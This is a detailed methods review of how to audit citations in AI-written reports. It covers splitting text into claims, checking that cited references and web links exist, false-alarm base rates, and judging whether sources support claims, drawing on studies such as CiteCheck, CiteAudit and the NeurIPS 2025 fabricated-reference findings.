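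Claimify's evaluation found the opposite weakness in VeriScore, whose claims covered only 56.1% of the checkable pieces of information in 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify covered 87.6% and SAFE 87.4%, but SAFE did so by extracting claims from nearly everything. It skipped just 6.5% of the sentences that contained no factual claim, compared with 88.3% for Claimify. Claimify's developers designed the test, but all methods ran on GPT-4o and the gaps are large. For an audit, Claimify is the best starting point of the three, although it also misses some claims.

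More recent work has mostly refined these methods. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. VeriScore needs about four hours on one graphics card to extract claims from 400 answers, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster version. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly on text with varying density of facts, and adjusts the splitting instead.

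*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is probably the most interesting successor for an audit. It stores each claim as a core statement with its qualifiers attached, and the checker marks which component is wrong. Claim 2 would become "the sides switch" with the qualifier "about every 45 minutes". Source A supports the core and contradicts the qualifier, so the claim gets half credit, and the log can list the number as the part to fix. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were only slightly closer to human scores than its rivals' were, with an average distance of 0.082 against 0.090 for VeriScore.

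Hand checks suggest that current models rarely distort text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one factual error in 410 claims, and 13 that were hard to understand without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers with citations, found faults in 11 of 120 split segments. Five were slight changes of meaning, and correcting the faulty splits barely changed the scores.

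### A good score with bad citations

None of these scores depends on the citations in the text. VeriScore, for example, uses each claim as a search query and compares the claim with the results. Claim 4 cites a fabricated source, B, but counts as supported because the database contains source E. The passage scores 0.67 even though only one of its four citations supports its claim, and deleting or shuffling all four wouldn't change the score.

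Whether a sentence has a citation can be nearly unrelated to whether it is supported. Min and colleagues found citations in 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. These figures come from a 2023 system and don't show how current systems cite, but they do show that a factuality score cannot replace a citation check. An audit can borrow this research's tools for splitting text into claims, but it needs its own measures.

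### Does finer splitting help?

Splitting a sentence into claims helps when the sentence is only partly right. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker that judges a three-part claim as a whole may approve it because two parts have strong evidence, even though the evidence contradicts the third. Judging the parts separately catches this error if one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. The paper also describes taking a majority vote over the parts, which would still approve the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same kind of error in its own system, which approved multi-part statements on partial evidence when it failed to split them.

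In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting a text into claims makes verdicts more accurate. They combined several splitters with several checkers and compared the results with those from checking the unsplit text. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

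| Texts | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore's splitter, which produces the most pieces, did the most damage to the better checkers. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A* be the checker's accuracy on the whole text, *A*′ its accuracy on the simpler pieces, *e* the chance that one search brings back misleading material, *D* the error from splitting and *E* the accumulated search error over all the pieces. Splitting helps only if

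*A*′ × (1 − *D*) × (1 − *E*) > *A* × (1 − *e*).

With invented numbers, suppose a claim splits into three pieces, *e* and *D* are both 5%, and all three searches must succeed, so 1 − *E* is 0.95³, or about 0.86. A strong checker that improves from 80% on the whole claim to 90% on the pieces falls from 76% to 73% overall. A weak one that improves from 60% to 80% rises from 57% to 65% overall.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues built inputs of one to nine sentences and varied the number of pieces each input was split into. Splitting single sentences into more pieces made the results worse. For longer inputs, the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences. An audit has to split a long report into sentences anyway. How much further to split them is an open question, but these results mostly favour little further splitting.

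Other studies reach similar results when the checker is good. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of those checkers, found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Two studies of numerical claims disagree. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a 31.6% improvement from splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) had a model reason about each claim several times, which already brought out the claim's different aspects. It found that splitting the claim into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions concerned side issues and misled the model.

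The evidence closest to a citation audit comes from AtomCite, which checks each claim whole against the cited page. When Qian and colleagues added a step that split claims into finer facts and required every fact to pass, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points across models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The 1.2-point drop for the OpenAI model was not statistically significant. These verdicts involved no search, so the loss must have come from the splitting and judging. Because every fact had to pass, one mistaken rejection was enough to fail a good citation. The effect is small, and it might shrink if a citation could pass without every fact passing.

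Splitting may still help if each piece gets its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 pieces, and annotators marked the sentences relevant to each piece. Splitting improved the verdicts significantly when the model got the marked evidence for each piece. When it got the same full set of articles for every piece, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Because people marked the evidence, an automatic audit would probably gain less from splitting.

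### What splitting can lose

Claim 6 shows how a careless split can make a text look better supported than it is. "People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds" could become "Some people have a slow nasal cycle" and "Some people catch fewer colds than others". Both are easy to support, but neither includes the connection between them, which is what needs checking. If an auditor found sources for both, the passage's precision would rise from 4 of 6 to 6 of 7, or 0.86, and the auditor might add two respectable citations to an unsupported sentence.

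Splitting can remove causes in the same way. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The splitter kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the reason. Song and colleagues point to the claim that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Separate sources for the win and the reputation do not show that the win solidified the reputation.

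A correct claim can also fail the check if it loses a qualifier when the text is split. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". Without the last three words, the claim conflicts with any source that counts the overseas departments, and an auditor might remove a good citation.

Hu and colleagues repaired some of this damage by having a model review its own splits against a list of common errors and revise them. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9% to 67.0%, just above the result without splitting.

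### A rule for choosing the unit

A claim should be the smallest statement that its author would still recognise as their point. An auditor should split a sentence at "and" when the two halves could have different sources, but keep dates, places, exceptions, causes and comparisons with the statement they belong to, even if the claim becomes long. The auditor should then check the claim whole, and split it further only if it fails, to find out which part is wrong. By this rule, the nasal-cycle passage has six claims. The auditor splits claim 2 only after source A has contradicted it, so that the author can see from the log that the sides do switch and the 45 minutes are the mistake.

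## Checking that each cited source exists

The auditor first has to find the three sources that the nasal-cycle passage cites, A, B and C. This means comparing the reference-list entry for a scholarly source with database records, or testing the link for a web page.

### The lookup, step by step

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a checker for AI-written scientific reports. Its steps are fairly typical:

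1. A program splits the reference into title, authors, year, web address and identifier. An identifier is a code that belongs to one work, such as a DOI (which most journal articles have) or an arXiv number. If the program's rules fail, a language model does the splitting.
2. If the reference looks like an arXiv paper, the program can look up its number there. It then searches for the title in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If no database has a similar enough title, a language model searches the web.
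3. A language model compares the reference with the best record from step 2 and scores their agreement from 0 to 10.
4. Fixed thresholds turn the score into a label: an exact match, a real work with some wrong details, or no such work.

For biomedical references, PubMed belongs in step 2 as well. The search takes 8.7 seconds per reference on average, and 13 seconds for fabricated ones, because the program usually searches more of the databases before it stops.

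CiteCheck measures how similar two titles are with

similarity = 100 × (1 − *d* / *m*),

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other and *m* is the length of the longer title. The misprint "Deep leaning" is one edit away from the 13 characters of "Deep learning", so it scores 92. The title only selects the candidate. The comparison in step 3 also has to cover the authors, year and identifier, and preferably the venue (the journal or conference).

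CiteCheck has three labels, but an audit needs four results:

| Result | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Match | A record agrees with the reference, apart from formatting |
| Correctable error | A record is clearly the intended work, but the reference has a wrong detail, such as the year or an author |
| No match | The searches worked, and no record fits |
| Undecided | A search failed, the databases don't cover this kind of source, or the evidence conflicts |

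### Fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026, the company GPTZero published a list of 100 hallucinated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, gives every reference with the reason for rejecting it. GPTZero sells the tool that found them, so it gains from alarming numbers, but anyone can repeat the lookups. The company scanned 4,841 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers, and found the 100 references in 51 or 53 of them (the article gives both numbers), including 13 in one paper.

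A few hallucinated citations are obvious. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have arXiv numbers that end in XXXX. Most look ordinary, and many combine details from real works. One has most of the author list from one paper, the title of a second and the arXiv number of a third.

More than a dozen of the 100 references have an arXiv number that leads to a different paper. arXiv numbers its papers consecutively within each month, so a made-up number in the usual format often belongs to a real paper. A checker that only tests whether the identifier works would pass all of these references. CiteCheck therefore has a second model review any reference whose identifier leads to a real paper with a dissimilar title. Without this review, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%.

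Some fabricated references are even harder to detect because they partly match a real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about language models. Nine of them kept the subject of a real work but had invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine also had the real work's correct arXiv number. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

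GPTZero's list includes real works whose authors or title a model has probably altered, so it is not a count of fabricated citations as this report defines them. One entry is a real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. *Hallucination Detector*, a 2026 paper about another checker, reports that a researcher named Ansari classified the same 100 references by hand, labeling 66 as total fabrications and 27 as real references with corrupted details. Most of those 27 would be correctable errors in an audit.

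A reference that matches nothing may still stand for a real source. After GPTZero published its list, one research team explained that a mistake had occurred when they generated a reference in their paper, and supplied the article they had meant. It had the same first author as the reference but a different title, year and arXiv number, and mostly different co-authors, so a search for the printed title could not have found it. Before recording "no match", an auditor should therefore also search for the first author together with the subject.

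Other conferences have the same problem as NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

### Real references that look fabricated

The preprint and the published version of a paper may differ in year, venue and identifier, and sometimes in title or authors. If the reference describes one version and the database record describes the other, a strict checker reports an error where there is none. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes running the tool RefChecker on 26 of its own references. RefChecker gave 19 warnings, all of them false alarms caused by differences between preprints and published versions or by different ways of writing a venue's name.

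A checker can avoid many such warnings by accepting a different year or venue when the title and authors match. It will then miss some references in which the year or venue is actually wrong, but this is worthwhile in an audit because a reader can still find the work.

Informal titles cause trouble too. *Fabricated citations*, a *Lancet* letter by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No article has that title, but there is one on depression and anxiety symptoms in people with intellectual disabilities as they enter adulthood, and the writer probably meant that one.

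İlter had to correct the first version of the same study because it had raised false alarms. In that version, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be resolved, and treated this as evidence of widespread hallucination. On rechecking those 939 citations, İlter found that none was fabricated. The program had read the references from PDF files, and its rule for recognising DOIs included text that came after the DOI, so valid DOIs failed to resolve. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second version, İlter took the references from the papers' source files, never counted a failed lookup as proof that a work does not exist, and judged the unresolved cases by hand. This left 13 fabricated references, or 0.14% of those that could be checked. The first version had missed nine of them because they were in papers from which it had extracted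 no citations.

A reference can also be missing from every database because the databases are incomplete. Crossref has more than 160 million DOIs and OpenAlex more than 250 million works, but their coverage of books, theses, reports and websites is patchy. When Topaz and colleagues checked references in biomedical papers, they had to exclude the 23% that had no PubMed number. Most of these were websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index.

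A list that should be complete provides better evidence of fabrication. A journal's table of contents lists every article in an issue, so if other articles fill the cited pages, the reference is wrong. GPTZero rejected one reference because the journal has no volume 14. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference, but with entirely wrong authors and a starting page where no paper in the proceedings begins. The page number shows an error, but the title belongs to a real work, so an audit should correct the entry instead of calling the source fabricated.

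### How well the tools perform

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 had problems ranging from a wrong venue to a work that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
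| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 28% of the correct references and missed nearly half of the problem references. HalRef flagged 75% of the correct references. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors mainly to faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and restrictions on automated searches. They recommend the tools for a first screening and advise checking every flagged reference by hand.

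The largest test is *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), with 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. Of the fakes, 2,500 are altered versions of real references and the other 467 come from manuscripts. *CiteAudit* counts a citation as fake if any main detail is wrong, so many of the fakes cite works that exist. Its own checker searches the web first and consults scholarly sources only for references it could not confirm.

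| Checker | Generated set: fakes caught / real ones flagged | Real-world set: fakes caught / real ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own | 97% / 4% | 95% / 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 0% | 78% / 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% / 14% | 75% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 94% | 75% / 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% / 17% | 72% / 47% |

The accuracy of CiteAudit's own checker fell only slightly, from 96.6% on the generated set to 94.9% on the real-world one. GPT-5.2 did far worse on the real-world set, where it flagged nearly half of the real references, compared with none in the generated set. This is probably because the real references in the generated set came from official bibliographic records, while those in the real-world set came from manuscripts and included authors' abbreviations and mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, was less accurate on the generated set, where it flagged almost everything.

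Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes resemble natural ones because GPTZero caught 72% of both. That may be true, but GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17% to 47% between the two sets, so the real references in them differ. The 72% is also well below the 99% of flawed citations that GPTZero claims to catch. Shi and colleagues built both the test and the checker that scored highest on it, so its lead should be treated with some caution. *HALLMARK* (2026), another test of citation checkers, handles the same conflict of interest by leaving its team's own tool out of the ranking.

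To test CiteCheck, Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 real physics citations. They left 356 unchanged, had GPT-4o-mini introduce small errors into 300, and had it turn the remaining 326 into references to non-existent papers. They used 190 citations to set the thresholds and 792 for the test. CiteCheck labeled 88.9% of the test citations correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples reached 83.2%. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy without examples from 64.8% to 73.7%.

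CiteCheck recognised nearly all the invented papers, scoring 98.3 out of 100 on combined precision and recall, against 81.7 for references with small errors. But the invented papers were probably easier to recognise than those a model invents unprompted, because Khajavi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to put a made-up name in each title, such as "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". They also chose real references that can be found online, 85% of them on arXiv, so the test can't show how often CiteCheck would reject an obscure book. The models that used web search without CiteCheck were told to treat any citation they could not verify as fabricated. That rule did little harm in this test, but in an audit it would remove genuine sources.

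CiteCheck treats a reference that scores from 1.25 up to 7.25 as a real work with wrong details. But under the scoring instructions, a 2 or a 3 means that the reference describes a different paper or is heavily corrupted. An audit that copied these thresholds might record a fabricated reference as a correctable error.

### Why about half the alarms can be false

Suppose a text has 100 citations, 5 of which are fabricated, and a checker catches 90% of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. On average, it flags 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 fabricated citations and 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 real ones. Slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, although it classifies roughly 95% of all the citations correctly.

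In general, if *b* is the share of citations that are fabricated, *r* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of real citations that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are true is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With these numbers, the share of alarms that are true is 4.5 / 9.25, or 49%. This share depends heavily on *b*, the proportion of citations that are fake. In CiteAudit's real-world set, 14% of citations were fake, and 75% of its own checker's alarms were true. If only 5% had been fake, about 49% of the same checker's alarms would have been true. If *b* were 0.39%, the excess rate that Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv, only about 7% would have been true.

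The example's 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. The lowest rate among the tools Badalova and Mayr tested was 28%, at which the same text would produce about 27 false alarms alongside the 4.5 correct ones.

*Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. It was deliberately cautious, so a few of the others may also be fabricated, but most were evidently false alarms. According to *HALLMARK*, the organisers of ICLR 2026, another AI conference, also reported a significant false-positive rate when they ran an automated checker on submissions. They rejected papers only for confirmed hallucinations.

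False alarms are the most severe problem in very large screenings. The 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found in PubMed Central were about one in 24,000 of those they checked. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of real references would have raised almost 4.9 million false alarms. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700, more than twice the number of fabricated references. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called these false alarms the team's biggest technical difficulty.

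The team used several filters in sequence. First, a program looked up each reference's PubMed number and compared that record with the reference. It discarded mismatches caused by faulty parsing, and a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) then discarded those that were only formatting differences, such as shortened titles. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the team counted a reference as fabricated only if it was in none of them. If the work existed but the number belonged to another article, the team recorded a reference error.

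Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and the system's precision was 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably not fabricated, which is very few for 97 million checks. But the team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and strict filters usually miss more. The system also skipped every reference without a PubMed number. A fabricated reference can have such a number only by using one that belongs to another article, so many probably had none and were never checked. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues had a much higher estimate for the same archive.

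An audit of one report has an easier task, since a person can look up nine or ten flagged references in an afternoon.

Topaz started the project after a near miss. A chatbot polishing a commentary for Topaz inserted a fabricated reference. Topaz overlooked it despite checking the citations several times, but a journal editor noticed it. An audit should therefore run on the final text, after the last edit by a language model.

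### Web links

Many AI-written reports cite web addresses instead of scholarly references. If an address does not work, the page may have disappeared, which makes it a stale link, or the model may have made the address up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their tool, urlhealth, works like this:

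1. It requests the page. If the server returns it, the link is live.
2. If the server replies that there is no such page, the tool looks for the address in the Wayback Machine.
3. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so the link is stale. If there is no copy, the tool labels the address as probably hallucinated.
4. If the server refuses the request, does not respond or gives some other error, the link is undecided.

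Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on ten AI systems and found that between 5% and 18% of cited addresses did not work, and between 3% and 13% had no trace in the archive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest share without a trace, at 3.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep-research mode had the highest, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep-research agent had many broken links (10.1%), but about two-thirds of them were stale, meaning that the archive had once saved them. The archive had never saved any of the broken addresses from four other OpenAI models. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

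The test that Rao and colleagues use counts some real pages as hallucinated, because they went offline and the archive had never saved them. A small mistake in copying a real address would have the same effect. It is therefore doubtful that their rates of hallucinated addresses are lower bounds, as they describe them. An auditor who finds no archived copy should still search for the page's title.

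The researchers then let three models use urlhealth to replace bad links while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which 0.6% of the model's links were stale and another 1.8% were probably hallucinated. Still, all three models improved a great deal. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ended with 7.5% broken links because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

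The figures below 1% also leave out undecided links, which made up 10% of the total for Gemini and about 20% for the other two. Most of these are caused by paywalls, slow servers and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 undecided links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked and 11% were dead. If the same share applies to the three models, another 1% to 2% of all their links are dead.

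The measured rate of broken links can vary greatly depending on how a checker counts links it can't classify. About 18% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 cited in a larger test were on Reddit, which limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues counted these as live after spot checks, which gave GPT-5.1 a broken-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them as broken would have raised the rate to 26.7%. Academic publishers often block automated visitors too, so an auditor will usually learn more about a journal article by searching a database than by testing its link.

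A model replacing a dead link can substitute any working page on the subject, so the auditor still needs to check that the new page supports the claim.

### Citation B

Suppose B's entry in the reference list has a title about the nasal cycle during sleep, two authors, a journal with volume and page numbers, and a DOI. The DOI works but leads to an article on another subject. Title searches in Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed find real articles on the nasal cycle, but none has a similar title or the same authors, so the result so far is "no match".

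The auditor then searches for each author together with the subject, in case the writer meant a real article, and finds nothing. Finally, the auditor checks the journal's table of contents, which lists a different article on the cited pages. The auditor can now log B as fabricated, with the table of contents and the mismatched DOI as evidence. A and C match their database records and pass this check, even though C has nothing to do with colds.

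## Judging whether a source supports the claim

The auditor has found A and C and can now read them to check whether they support the sentences that cite them. This requires a standard for what counts as support, and researchers developed one for human readers before they tried to automate the judgment.

### The human standard

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, named their standard Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence

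"According to *P*, *s*."

The test applies to the decontextualised statement, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the statement passes even though the source doesn't state his age, because any reader can do the subtraction. Other inferences are less certain. Rashkin and colleagues list as a hard case a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, cited for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim means the cinema versions.

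In one study, annotators worked in two stages. They first read the statement without the source and decided whether they understood it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the statement. The order matters because readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill the gaps in a vague statement. A statement failed if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail.

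Five annotators judged each item. On four datasets, any two of them agreed about attribution 88% to 92% of the time. Two of the researchers also judged 50 items from each of two datasets, and the annotators matched the researchers' consensus 86% of the time on one and 78% on the other. The researchers were usually stricter. In one case, an answer named John Mayer as the founder of a charity fund, but the document's sentence about founding the fund gave only the surname. The annotators accepted the answer and the researchers did not. It is unreasonable to expect a program to agree with people much more often than trained people agree with experts.

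### How an entailment model scores a claim

An entailment model is a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Each training example pairs a passage with a statement and is labeled by whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a citation, a program gives the model the claim and a passage from the source.

*MiniCheck*, the 2024 checker mentioned earlier, is a good example of the type. The program pairs the claim *c* with each document *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and the model returns a score *M*(*D*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for each pair. The claim counts as supported if

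max *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*) > 0.5,

where the maximum runs over all the documents. With scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the third document is enough. The rule has a weakness, since two documents that each prove half of a claim may both score low, and the maximum can't add them up.

MiniCheck is a model trained to detect when a document supports only part of a claim. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that prove a claim only when read together, then one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them. The model learned to accept the claim for the first document and reject it for the second. On ten datasets with human labels, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

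MiniCheck has two drawbacks for an audit. It gives the same label, "unsupported", to claims the source contradicts and claims the source leaves open, but an author needs to know which is the case. It also outputs only a score, which doesn't show a reviewer which word of the claim the source doesn't support.

### Language models that give reasons

A general language model can do the same job from written instructions, and it can return a passage and an explanation with its verdict. *InsightRAG* (2026), which covers a system for writing literature surveys, includes a complete prompt for this. The model receives one claim and the full text of one cited paper, with page markers. It must read the whole text, use no outside information, and infer nothing from the title. It then returns a verdict of "fully supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", along with the strongest passage and its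 page number. The model's explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict, but a reviewer can still look up the passage.

In 2024, language models were mediocre at judging whether a source supports a claim. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets into one yes-or-no test in which half the claims had support. It scored models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. On four of the datasets, GPT-4 averaged 67% when it answered directly and 73% when it reasoned first. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model reached 72%. GPT-4 accepted too many unsupported claims, especially on questions written by experts in various fields, where it made this error in 33% of all cases without reasoning and 26% with it. Training GPT-3.5 on the task raised its score to around 80%.

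Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 mistakes by GPT-3.5. In over 66% of them, the model had missed a detail, such as a number, or had failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page while the model had only an extract from it, so a better judge would not have fixed them.

### The verdicts

Labels vary considerably across three recent systems. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) checks individual citations against the full text of the source. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) is a tool for peer reviewers that checks whole manuscripts. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades citation errors by severity. The table compares their labels with the verdicts an audit needs.

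| Audit verdict | What the auditor found | Haan | Mocan and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source backs the whole claim | Supported | Supported | Accurate |
| Partly supported | The source backs a weaker or narrower claim | Partially supported | Partially supported | Minor error |
| Unsupported | The source doesn't address the claim | Unsupported | Not enough information | Major error |
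| Contradicted | The source conflicts with the claim | Unsupported | Not supported | Major error |
| Undecided | The auditor could not read enough of the source, or its meaning is unclear | Uncertain | Not enough information | No such label |

"Not supported" in one system therefore means something different from "unsupported" in another, so comparing their error rates requires checking the definitions first. He et al. derive their three grades from six categories. Major errors include citing an unrelated paper, citing a paper on the right subject that never discusses the claim, misreporting a figure, and stating the opposite of the source. If several categories apply, the annotator records the most serious.

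An audit should keep all five verdicts separate because they call for different responses. In particular, it must not count "undecided" as "unsupported". The InsightRAG evaluation counts any reference whose text could not be verified as unsupported, without having a model check it. That may be acceptable for scoring a system, but in an audit it would mean rejecting good citations because their sources are behind a paywall.

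### Why partial support is the hardest

A partly supported claim usually has the same subject, the same vocabulary and often the same numbers as its source. What separates them may be a single missing word. These examples use the real recordings behind source A and one invented survey:

- The source reports that one nostril stayed dominant for about two hours on average while people were awake. The text states that one nostril stays dominant for about two hours. It has dropped a condition.
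- The source measured healthy people. The text gives the same average for "everyone, with or without nasal disease". It has widened the population.
- A survey finds that people with a slow nasal cycle report fewer colds. The text states that a slow cycle prevents colds. It has turned a correlation into a cause.

Careful readers can disagree about the first claim. Leaving out "while awake" does little harm in a general introduction to the nose, but it is a real error in an article about sleep. All three claims would fail under the AIS instructions. He and colleagues would call them minor errors if the source clearly backs some part of the claim. The summary figure in *InsightRAG* counts partial support as support, so all three would count as good citations.

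*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how much this choice matters. The study had language models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that came with one. Most models did well when partial support also counted, and outright contradictions were rare. The study sorted the shortfalls into added detail, causal claims, scope and strength. When a quotation fell short, it was usually relevant, but the model had claimed somewhat more than it contained.

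Haan's examples show that the boundaries between labels can be unclear. The claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in heart disease risk counts as partially supported by a source that reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies. The claim that vitamin D supplements prevent "all cases" of osteoporosis counts as uncertain when the source describes varying effectiveness. But a treatment that works to varying degrees does not prevent all cases, so "contradicted" seems the better label. It would be safer to reserve "undecided" for sources that the auditor couldn't read or understand.

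Models also overuse the label "partially supported". The public datasets on which Mocan and colleagues tested their tool have no such label, so the researchers scored each test twice, counting the tool's partial verdicts first as "supported" and then as "not enough information". On SciFact, a set of scientific claims and abstracts, accuracy was 91% the first way and 65% the second. On Citation-Integrity, which contains real citations from biomedical papers, it was 72% and 32%. The two scores differ only in how they treat partial verdicts, so in at least 26% of the SciFact cases and 40% of the Citation-Integrity cases, the tool gave a partial verdict to a claim that people had marked as supported. Some of those claims may have been slightly overstated, since the human labels were coarser. But an auditor who treated every partial verdict as an error would needlessly change many sound citations.

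### Abstract or full text

Abstracts are nearly always free and easy to search, but they leave out most of the conditions and exceptions that decide whether support is full or partial. Full papers have those details but can be hard to obtain. Mocan and colleagues tried to download 992 references cited in 23 papers and found the full text of 57.6%. The share was 86% in computer science and physics but 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 works they did not get, 231 had no free copy anywhere, and 113 had a free copy that the download tool missed. When they checked the downloads, 93% were the cited work. The other 7% matter because a judge reading the wrong paper will probably report that the citation is unsupported.

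Having the full text is not enough either. Mocan and colleagues tested whether their tool included the passage that annotators had marked as evidence among the three it returned. It did so for 98% of claims checked against abstracts and 68% of claims checked against complete papers. (These were small tests, with 64 and 65 claims.)

He and colleagues found that full text may be no more useful than an abstract if the search within it is poor. They trained nine fairly small models to assign one of their three grades and varied the evidence provided. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.44 with the abstract alone and 0.43 to 0.44 with sentences retrieved from the full paper using the citing sentence as the query. It rose to 0.55 when GPT-5-mini searched the paper using a rewritten version of the claim, and hand-picked sentences did no better.

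An auditor who has only the abstract can confirm a claim that the abstract plainly supports. If the abstract doesn't address the claim, the verdict should be "undecided", because the support may be in the body of the paper.

### Selecting passages

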